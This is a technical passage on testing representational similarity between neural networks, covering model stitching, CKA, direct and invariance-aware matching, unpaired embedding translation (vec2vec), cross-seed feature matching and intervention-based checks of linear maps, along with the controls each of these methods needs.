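Csiszárik and colleagues found the same disagreement between CKA and stitching accuracy with a different experiment. They stitched a network to itself, starting with a stitch that left the activations unchanged, then trained the stitch to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. When they trained stitches between two different networks, starting from the best direct match, CKA tended to fall as the stitched network got better at its task.

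These results show that CKA is a poor guide to whether a classifier can use a layer, but not that the layers hold the same variables. The directions that "don't matter for classification" could encode anything about the image other than its class, and a test of whether one layer determines another has to include those directions too.

### Stitching colors, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, set out to stitch networks that they knew had learned different things. They started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave each digit its own background color, so that either the shape or the color was enough to identify the class. They call this the Correlated dataset. They then trained image classifiers on variants of it:

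- The Digit network saw digits on random backgrounds and had to name the digit.
- The Color network saw the same kind of images and had to name the color.
- The Color-Only network saw plain colored squares with no digit at all.

The table shows accuracy on the Correlated images, with the stitch placed before the first of the network's four main blocks:

| Network | On its own | Feeding the Digit network | Fed by the Digit network |
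|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Color | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Color-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

By the usual standard, a network that only ever learned colors is fully compatible with one that had to ignore them. The results also undermine the idea that stitching shows which representation is better. Color-Only and the Digit network each improved the other, so by that reasoning each would be better than the other. Part of the gain comes from the stitch itself, which had trained on Correlated images when the Digit network hadn't. The Digit network did better when stitched to its own later layers than it did intact, so its original accuracy is a slightly low baseline.

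Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images used to train and test the stitch, which ruled out the possibility that shape information leaks through a network that does not need it. They fed the Color-Only network's activations for plain colored squares into a network trained on ordinary gray digits, with each color standing for one digit. The stitched network scored 100% on the colored squares at every layer they tried, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on real digits.

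Next they replaced the sender's activations with random vectors. They drew one vector for each of the ten classes and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. A stitch could turn these copies into activations that the Digit network classified at least as accurately as it classified Correlated images.

They repeated the experiment with larger networks. One receiver was trained on ImageNet and another on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have misleading textures, so a network has to rely on shape. A third identified ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs. Its sender was an ImageNet network given pictures from ten classes, each assigned to one species.

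| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

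Each column gives the accuracy when the stitch comes just before that part of the receiver. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on, except for the Stylized network, whose baseline is its higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

The birdsong result is weaker than it looks. The only stitch that beat the baseline came just before the final classifier, which is a single linear layer. If W is that layer's weight matrix and S is the stitch, the stitched network multiplies the sender's activations by WS. With ten classes and many more neurons, S can normally make WS equal to any matrix of the same size, so the receiver has no influence on the result. The 88.4% is the accuracy of a linear probe on the ImageNet network. The random-cluster result is more convincing, because at block 3 the activations still had to pass through several nonlinear blocks of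 a network with 1,000 classes.

Smith and colleagues also stitched together networks that are not classifiers. They joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits, and the combined network turned pictures of clothes into recognizable digits.

### Why separate clusters are enough

A little linear algebra explains these successes. Suppose the sender's activations for each class k lie close to a center cₖ, and the centers are linearly independent. There is then a linear map S that sends each center wherever we choose:

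S cₖ = tₖ for every class k

We can set tₖ to the receiver's activations for an image that it confidently assigns to class k. The stitched network then gives label k to everything near cₖ, whether the clusters came from shapes, colors or a random number generator.

A 1×1 convolution has less freedom because it applies the same map at every position. This could be why random clusters failed at the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, though Smith and colleagues suggest that they might have succeeded with longer training.

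They tested the explanation by adding more noise to the clusters for a network trained on gray digits. As the spread grew from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, starting above the receiver's original 98% and ending below it. Adjusting the spread can therefore make pure noise "better" or "worse" than a real representation.

In the most telling test, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. The correct translation between a layer and itself changes nothing, and it would have scored close to zero on the shifted labels. Yet in the later layers the stitch reached full accuracy by learning to move clusters of activations around. The accuracy did not reveal that the stitch had matched every variable with the wrong one.

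Smith and colleagues also object to citing successful stitches as evidence for Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Random clusters stitch very well even though they contain no model of reality.

### Late layers feeding early ones

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues had earlier found signs of this problem in *Model Stitching* (2023). They trained 16 small image classifiers with different numbers of blocks and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. A late layer of the sender could feed almost any earlier layer of the receiver with high accuracy, although they had expected each layer to fit only one or two layers of the other network. Which layers it could feed depended on its relative depth, so a layer halfway through one network could feed any layer in the first half of another.

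This is odd if stitching measures similarity, because early layers contain fine detail that later ones supposedly discard. Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The late layers might keep the detail, or the stitch might be "hacking" the receiver with activations unlike the expected ones that still produce the right label. To find out, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the expected ones. Stitches trained on the task usually produced activations further from the expected ones than stitches trained to match them directly, but the gap was smaller than they had predicted, and they called the result inconclusive.

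Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. For each layer of the receiver, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activations for CIFAR-10 images from its activations for unrelated images, then ran it on the stitched activations. After task-loss matching, the detector could usually distinguish these from normal ones, often perfectly, although most of the stitched networks were very accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training had started from a stitch that changed nothing. When direct matching gave high accuracy, however, the activations looked normal.

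They also tested whether each method could identify the right layer, either within one network or in a copy trained from a different seed. They used ten copies of a residual network with eight blocks and ten of a vision transformer with twelve, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the residual network and 8.3% for the transformer.

| Measure | Same network, residual | Same network, transformer | Other seed, residual | Other seed, transformer |
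|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by fitting error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often rates another layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because many stitches within a network are close to 100% accurate, so small differences from training can decide which one ranks first. Matching layers across seeds, as in Kornblith and colleagues' test, also favors measures of geometry. The detector's results are better evidence against task-loss matching, because they show directly that the stitch is not reproducing the receiver's variables.

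Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise. In tests modeled on those of Ding and colleagues, the accuracy of networks stitched this way tracked differences in what linear probes could decode, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across two designs and three datasets. CKA, PWCCA and the Procrustes distance each did much worse in at least one case. The whole study took about 40,000 stitches and more than a year and a half of computing time on a single graphics card, so direct matching is not a low-compute replacement for CKA.

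Direct matching doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the sender's activations encode only the class, the best linear prediction of the receiver's activations is their average for that class. In a late layer, the receiver will probably classify that average correctly. Accuracy would then be high, and only the fitting error would show that every other variable was missing.

### Testing what the sender ignores

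Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a repair based on the differences between images that a network ignores. Their procedure is:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels for 200 steps, until the sender's activations for the new image x′ nearly equal those for x.
2. Run the intact receiver on x′ and record its response.
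3. Train the stitch so that the stitched network gives the same response to x′.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its label probabilities agree with those of the intact receiver.

The sender responds almost identically to x and x′. If the receiver does too, its response to x′ is a good guide to its response to x, and the stitch learns a useful map. If the receiver responds to x′ differently, the stitch learns the wrong responses and does badly on ordinary images. Step 2 is essential because the original labels contain no information about how the receiver responds. If the stitch trains on those labels instead, the new images change almost nothing.

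Athanasiadis and colleagues first tried four senders with one CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images where a few colored pixels revealed the class. The pixel network did barely better than chance once those pixels were removed, yet it still scored as highly similar to the receiver in the deep layers under ordinary stitching, even with direct matching. With the new procedure, agreement fell faster for each successive sender in this list, and soon reached chance for the pixel network.

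They then tested whether a stitch would use clues that neither network had seen in training. They fed activations from a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 receiver, and added pixel patterns that marked each image's class to the images used to train and test the stitch. With ordinary stitches, agreement dropped when the researchers swapped the patterns between classes in the test images, which showed that these stitches relied on the patterns. The new procedure greatly reduced this drop, often to almost nothing.

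The third test compared ordinary classifiers with robust ones, which are trained to resist small image changes designed to fool them. Ordinary stitching had suggested that the two kinds were similar. The new procedure showed clear differences between them, and pairs of robust networks scored as the most alike.

This repair comes closer to testing determination than any other form of stitching. B is a function of A only if any two inputs with the same activations in A also have the same activations in B, so a pair of images that A represents identically and B represents differently is a counterexample. But the match in A is only approximate, and the images start as noise and may look nothing like a photograph. B could still be a function of A on every natural image, so a low score may reflect only how the networks respond to unnatural inputs. This could explain why even two copies trained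 from different seeds lose some agreement.

The procedure was tested only on image classifiers, and no version of the training objective was best for every network design. A version that matched only the receiver's outputs failed to stitch one large vision transformer to itself, even though a perfect solution existed. The procedure also cannot be used on random clusters, because they have no images to adjust.

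### What success and failure prove

A successful task-loss stitch proves that the sender's layer contains the label in a form that the stitch and the receiver's later layers can extract. We can put a number on this. If a stitched network is right on 95% of images from ten equally common classes, Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty about the label Y given the sender's layer A:

H(Y|A) ≤ h(0.05) + 0.05 × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.44 bits

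Here h(0.05) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with a 5% chance of "yes". The label has 3.3 bits of entropy, so the layer holds at least 2.9 bits about it. Even a perfect stitch could prove only that the layer holds at least 3.3 bits, while a detailed layer may hold hundreds.

A failed stitch is harder to interpret, because the sender may lack the information or may hold it in a form that a linear stitch can't convert. For example, network A from the first section stores a code from 0 to 3 as a single number. That number determines the code's parity exactly, but a receiver that applies a threshold to the parity would be right on at most three of the four codes after a linear stitch from A. A stitch can also fail because of poor training. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches from 50 random starting points, and some got stuck at poor solutions, so a stitch's accuracy is only a lower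 bound on the best accuracy possible.

Still, because task-loss matching is so lenient, the failure of a well-trained stitch is informative. Balogh and Jelasity accept it as evidence that two layers are not functionally similar. To rule out bad training, one can first stitch the receiver to itself with the same settings, starting the stitch from random weights.

Stitching in one direction can't show that two layers are equivalent. A network that recognizes 100 breeds of dog and cat could feed one that only separates dogs from cats, but the reverse would fail if the second network had discarded the information about breed. Success in both directions is therefore necessary for equivalence in this sense but not sufficient, since the Digit and Color-Only networks passed both ways.

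Several controls help to show what a high accuracy means:

| Control | If it scores as high as the real sender |
|---|---|
| Untrained sender | The result doesn't depend on anything the sender learned |
| Random clusters, one per class | Separable classes are enough to explain the result |
| Real sender, with the classes relabeled | The stitch can rearrange classes freely, so accuracy doesn't show that variables correspond |
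| Receiver stitched to itself | The receiver's own layer does equally well, so any gain over the intact receiver may come from the stitch |

The most common control is an untrained sender, which would have caught some of the cases above. Smith and colleagues found that the digit classifier also reached 100% when fed activations from an untrained network given colored squares. Bansal and colleagues found low penalties for untrained senders in early layers and high ones in later layers, so a good stitch between early layers is weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing. But this control wouldn't detect when a sender has learned to separate the classes using different clues.

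Relabeling has to apply to whole classes, for instance by calling every 7 an 8. If each image gets its own random label, the experiment only tests whether the stitch can memorize its training images, and accuracy on new images will be near chance for any sender.

When two clues normally occur together, the best check is to test the trained stitch on images where they don't. For example, one could train a stitch from the Color network to the Digit network on Correlated images, then test it on digits with random backgrounds. If the output follows the background, the stitch has passed on the color and not the shape.

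One can also look for shared variables other than the class by subtracting each class's average activations from both layers before direct matching, then measuring R² on new images. If the layers share only the class, R² will be about zero, even if the stitched network is accurate.

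## Testing an explicit translation between two networks

A stitched network can be accurate even when its connecting layer matches the wrong variables. To test whether a map is a correct translation, a researcher can compare its output with the second network's own activations on each input. The researcher can then check whether the map works for single features, and whether a change made in one network has the same effect when the map translates it into the other.

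### Predicting each network from the other

The basic test has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into three groups.
2. On the first group, fit a map from A to B and a separate map from B to A.
3. Use the second group to choose any settings, such as which layers to compare.
4. Calculate R² in each direction on the third group.

Related inputs have to stay in the same group. If sentences from one article end up in both the first and third groups, the map can score well on supposedly new inputs that hardly differ from those used to fit it.

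Scoring a map on the same inputs used to fit it is even worse. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a linear map between two language models passed if its R² was above 0.5. When the researchers fitted and scored the maps on the same eight inputs, 80% of the cases they had deliberately broken passed. With 8,192 inputs, 20% still passed.

R² also gives more weight to neurons with high variance. For the earlier mismatched pair, (10a, b) and (10a, c), R² is 0.99 in both directions. If we first divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, it falls to 0.5, a more sensible value for two layers that share one of their two variables.

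### How a flexible map can create agreement

Testing the map on new inputs guards against memorization, but a map can still pass by doing much of the computation itself. For example, nonlinear maps appeared to find an algorithm in untrained Pythia models.

A different problem arises when researchers reshape both representations before comparing them. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady, 2026) studies methods that align brain recordings (EEG) from different people. Nobody knows how much structure real people share, so the researchers also built an artificial test with a known answer. Each of the 12 artificial subjects had its own version of a common arrangement of six classes, plus its own distortion. The researchers trained a small network to name the class, then used RSA on new trials to measure how similarly its last hidden layer arranged the classes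 for different subjects.

| Alignment applied to each subject | Agreement when the true value is 0.30 | Agreement when the true value is 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.694 |
| Subtract the mean | 0.461 | 0.694 |
| Standardize each neuron | 0.462 | 0.731 |
| Match the covariances to a shared reference | 0.837 | 0.945 |

The last method is the most flexible because it can mix neurons as well as rescale them. Its estimate of the subjects' similarity was nearly correct when they had the same arrangement, but far too high when they shared only part of it. Even the unaligned score was too high, perhaps because training one network on all the subjects had already pulled their classes into similar positions.

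Testing on new trials did not reveal the inflation, and neither did the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest agreement possible given the reliability of the data. The ceiling rose from 0.626 to 0.898 along with the score, so the most inflated result was also the closest to its ceiling.

One useful control is to repeat the analysis with less flexible maps. Agreement that appears only with the most flexible maps is suspect. A second control is to run the whole procedure on artificial data that share a known part of their structure. Data that share all of it aren't enough, because the flexible method did well on those. The estimated size of the inflation comes from one small artificial set-up and may not apply elsewhere. Ordinary regression is less exposed to this problem because B's activations stay fixed while the map changes.

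### Linear maps between separately trained image models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, used the regression test on two image models trained separately on the same scenes from different viewpoints. Each model learned to predict the representation of a hidden part of an image from the visible part, an approach called JEPA. They then fitted a linear map between the models' representations on matched pairs of views and tested it on new pairs.

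R² was 0.891 for toy objects photographed from angles 160° apart, and 0.852 for the front and rear cameras of a car, whose pictures hardly overlap. The ImageNet result is less clear, because the paper reports 0.873 in one comparison and 0.489 in another that appears to use the same method.

Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument starts from a model that makes no prediction errors. If f is its encoder and p its predictor, then for any invertible matrix A, the encoder Af with the predictor A p(A⁻¹z) also makes no errors. Training therefore can't favor one set of coordinates over another. But the same substitution works for any invertible function, linear or not, so it doesn't explain why the map between two models should be linear. They acknowledge that their arguments don't guarantee a linear relationship.

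They also assume that both models learn the same predictive factors from the same environment, that neither representation collapses into a few dimensions, and that the pairs used to fit the map are correctly matched. When they mismatched 30% of the toy pairs, R² fell from 0.891 to 0.692.

The controls make the main result less striking. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the toy pictures, destroying the objects' shapes, R² was still 0.616. An R² of 0.6 is therefore close to a baseline here and is not evidence that the two models represent objects similarly. The rank correlation between distances in the two models was more sensitive to scrambling, falling from 0.872 to 0.280. The linear relationship is also not specific to JEPA, since MoCo v3, a model trained with a contrastive method, reached an R² of 0.987 on the same toys.

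The map also did little to help move a linear probe from one model to the other. The translated probe was 51.7% accurate, compared with 49.6% for the original probe applied without translation.

### Translation learned without pairs

In all of these regressions, the researcher pairs the activations before fitting the map. A harder test is to fit the map to two unpaired collections of activations and check whether it recovers the correct pairing. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, describes work that aligned word representations across languages in this way, and later work that aligned speech with text. The speech results were worse than those of methods trained on pairs.

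Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. They gave their system, vec2vec, a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passage in common. The system translates by mapping each embedding into a shared space and then out into the other model's space. Its training has four goals:

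- A separate network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones. Another should be unable to tell which model an embedding in the shared space came from.
- An embedding mapped into the shared space and back to its own model should return to where it started.
- So should an embedding translated to the other model and back.
- Dot products between embeddings should stay consistent after translation.

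Matching distributions, passing the round-trip test or preserving dot products is not enough on its own. In Notaro and colleagues' EEG data, recentering each person's recordings reduced the accuracy of identifying the person from 96% to chance, but did not change the distances between that person's imagined movements. So two collections can become hard to tell apart even if their contents don't match. Any invertible map passes the round-trip test when paired with its inverse, and any rotation preserves dot products. Together, the goals favor a map that preserves the geometry and whose outputs match the other model's distribution.

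To test the translations, Jha and colleagues embedded new passages with both models. They counted a translation as correct if, among 8,192 candidates, the real embedding closest to the translated one came from the same passage. The five main models gave 20 translations, counting each direction separately. Six of these were between models built on the same base network, BERT. Those models' embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time without translation, so these six are no evidence for the method. For the other 14, translation raised the share of correct matches from almost zero to between 82% and 100%.

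The average cosine similarity between translated and real embeddings was 0.74 to 0.87 for these 14, but this measure is less informative. From the model GTR to the model E5, vec2vec had a cosine of 0.83 and matched 84% of passages. A baseline that knew all the candidate embeddings and looked for the best overall assignment had the same cosine but matched almost none.

### Why success without pairs is stronger evidence

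If we shuffle B's vectors so that each is paired with the wrong passage, a flexible enough regression will still fit the pairs. Vec2vec trains on the two collections without any pairing, so shuffling doesn't change its training data, and it can't memorize pairs as a lookup table would. It can match vectors using only the shapes of the two collections, so it can find the right partners only if those shapes are similar and irregular enough to fit together in one way.

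This is strong evidence that the embedding models share geometry, but it doesn't show that each embedding determines the other. Picking one passage out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits of information, and an embedding with 768 numbers could hold far more.

Both training collections also came from the same source, questions and answers based on Wikipedia. On medical records, which resemble each other more than ordinary passages do, accuracy for the 14 translations fell to between 1% and 60%. Translations to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, were correct between 0% and 72% of the time. The study used only the final output of models trained to place similar texts close together, so it doesn't show that the method would work on hidden layers.

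Failure to learn a translation is much weaker evidence, because the training is fragile. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several random starts. In one translation, accuracy fell from 91% to about zero when they removed any one of the round-trip goal, the dot-product goal, the discriminator for the shared space, or the tuning of the training settings. Accuracy was 1% when they used 10,000 embeddings from the first model instead of a million. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces this demanding training with linear maps.

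### Matching single features across seeds

A map can predict a layer well overall and still lose a particular variable. McCann tested individual features in nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, and in copies of a tiny two-layer transformer trained on Dyck-3, which involves checking nested brackets of three types. He used sparse autoencoders as dictionaries, with each learned direction as a candidate feature.

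The rotations fitted between Pythia copies were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the copies seem to share no preferred coordinates. After rotation, an autoencoder trained on one copy explained 85–99% of the variance in another.

However, good reconstruction is a weak test of whether features match. In the small transformer, random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations also scored 94–98%. A rotation could therefore score well by lining up the directions of highest variance, even if it matched features incorrectly.

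A better test is whether the same feature is active on the same words. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. After rotation, between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation carries over information about features, but many of them don't match closely.

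McCann also reports that when he trained a separate autoencoder on each copy, over 99% of the directions at intermediate layers closely matched one in the other copy, without any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.16, but the best matches he found averaged above 0.9. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many directions barely moved during training. He found that these matches did not predict whether an autoencoder would work on another copy.

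### When steering vectors transfer

McCann made each steering vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of input from those for another, then added it unchanged to the activations of other copies.

In the main experiment with the small transformer, all copies had the same fixed input and output weights. A vector that changed the reported nesting depth worked almost equally well in every copy. A second vector, which suppressed the signal for invalid brackets, had to be about four times as strong to work in the other copies. A third, for closing brackets, had no effect at low strength in its own network but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points in the others. McCann attributes these differences to the shared output weights, which fix the meaning of some directions but leave others free to rotate.

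The Pythia copies had no weights in common. At every strength tested, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much in other copies as in their own. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured the change with KL divergence, which is never negative and so can't show which way the output moved. The result shows that the vectors had the wrong effect, but not that it was the opposite one.

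We would also expect this if the copies share variables in different coordinates. If b = Ra for some rotation R, adding v to a has the same effect as adding Rv to b. Adding the unrotated v to b pushes the second network in an arbitrary direction. McCann recommends rotating the vector first but reports no test of rotated vectors, so these experiments don't show whether steering transfers once the coordinates match.

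### Carrying a change from one network to the other

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a test of this kind, using a fitted linear map W in place of a rotation. The researchers take the difference δ between the activations for two texts and add it to model A at one position. They add Wδ to model B at the same position, then compare the effects:

change in A = output of A with a + δ − output of A with a

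change in B = output of B with b + Wδ − output of B with b

If W translates correctly, changes that make a word more likely in A should make it more likely in B. The score is the correlation between the two sets of changes over many interventions, after subtracting what different changes have in common. A map passes if the median correlation is above 0.2.

The researchers applied this to four pairs of layers from Pythia models of different sizes, with 480 interventions per pair. They compared it with a descriptive test, which a map passed if either its R² on new text or the linear CKA between the layers was above 0.5. For each pair they tried the genuine map and five null cases:

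| Case | Median R² | Median CKA | Median effect correlation | Passed R² or CKA | Passed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Inputs paired at random | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Genuine map, then a random rotation | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Random target with the same covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
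| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Untrained model as the target | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20 null cases, and the intervention test rejected all of them. All 12 acceptances came from CKA, which compares the two original sets of activations and ignores W, so its score doesn't change when the map is broken. R² alone accepted only two null cases, both with maps fitted on disjoint text. The result is strong evidence against using CKA to check a particular map, but only mild evidence against using prediction on new inputs.

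Those two cases still show that a map can predict most of a layer's variance but transfer none of the layer's effects. One possible reason is that a few positions, such as the first word, have unusually large activations whatever the text. A map could then get a high R² just by predicting which positions those are.

The results also depend on how the intervention is done. In an earlier version, the researchers replaced the activations at every position with a single average vector. This pushed both models towards the same common words, and a control using random words scored 0.70, higher than the genuine map's 0.39. Changing one position at a time removed most of that shared response.

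### What a successful intervention leaves open

The researchers repeated the experiment on three pairs of protein language models. The descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 null cases, and the intervention test accepted none. The genuine maps had a median effect correlation of about 1.00 but a median R² of only 0.47, so they preserved what mattered for the output while leaving about half of the variance in the second layer unpredicted. Passing the intervention test therefore shows that two networks use certain variables in the same way, but it doesn't show that one layer determines the other. A map could omit a variable that neither network's output depends on without affecting the score. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a map that doubled every change could pass.

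The tests were also small in scale. The largest Pythia model had 410 million parameters and the largest protein model 150 million, and every map ran from a smaller model to a larger one. Even if the 20 null cases were independent, rejecting all of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-acceptance rate of up to 14%. At the same confidence level, accepting all four genuine maps is compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 47%. The null cases were also easy in one respect, because each broke the correspondence almost completely. A harder test would use maps that translate most variables correctly and swap a few, such as singular and plural.

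Finally, the two models need comparable outputs. The Pythia models share a vocabulary, but the researchers could not apply the test to a chemistry model and an English one. For language models with different vocabularies, one could compare the effects on a small set of answers that both can give, such as "yes" and "no", but this would test only the variables that affect those answers.
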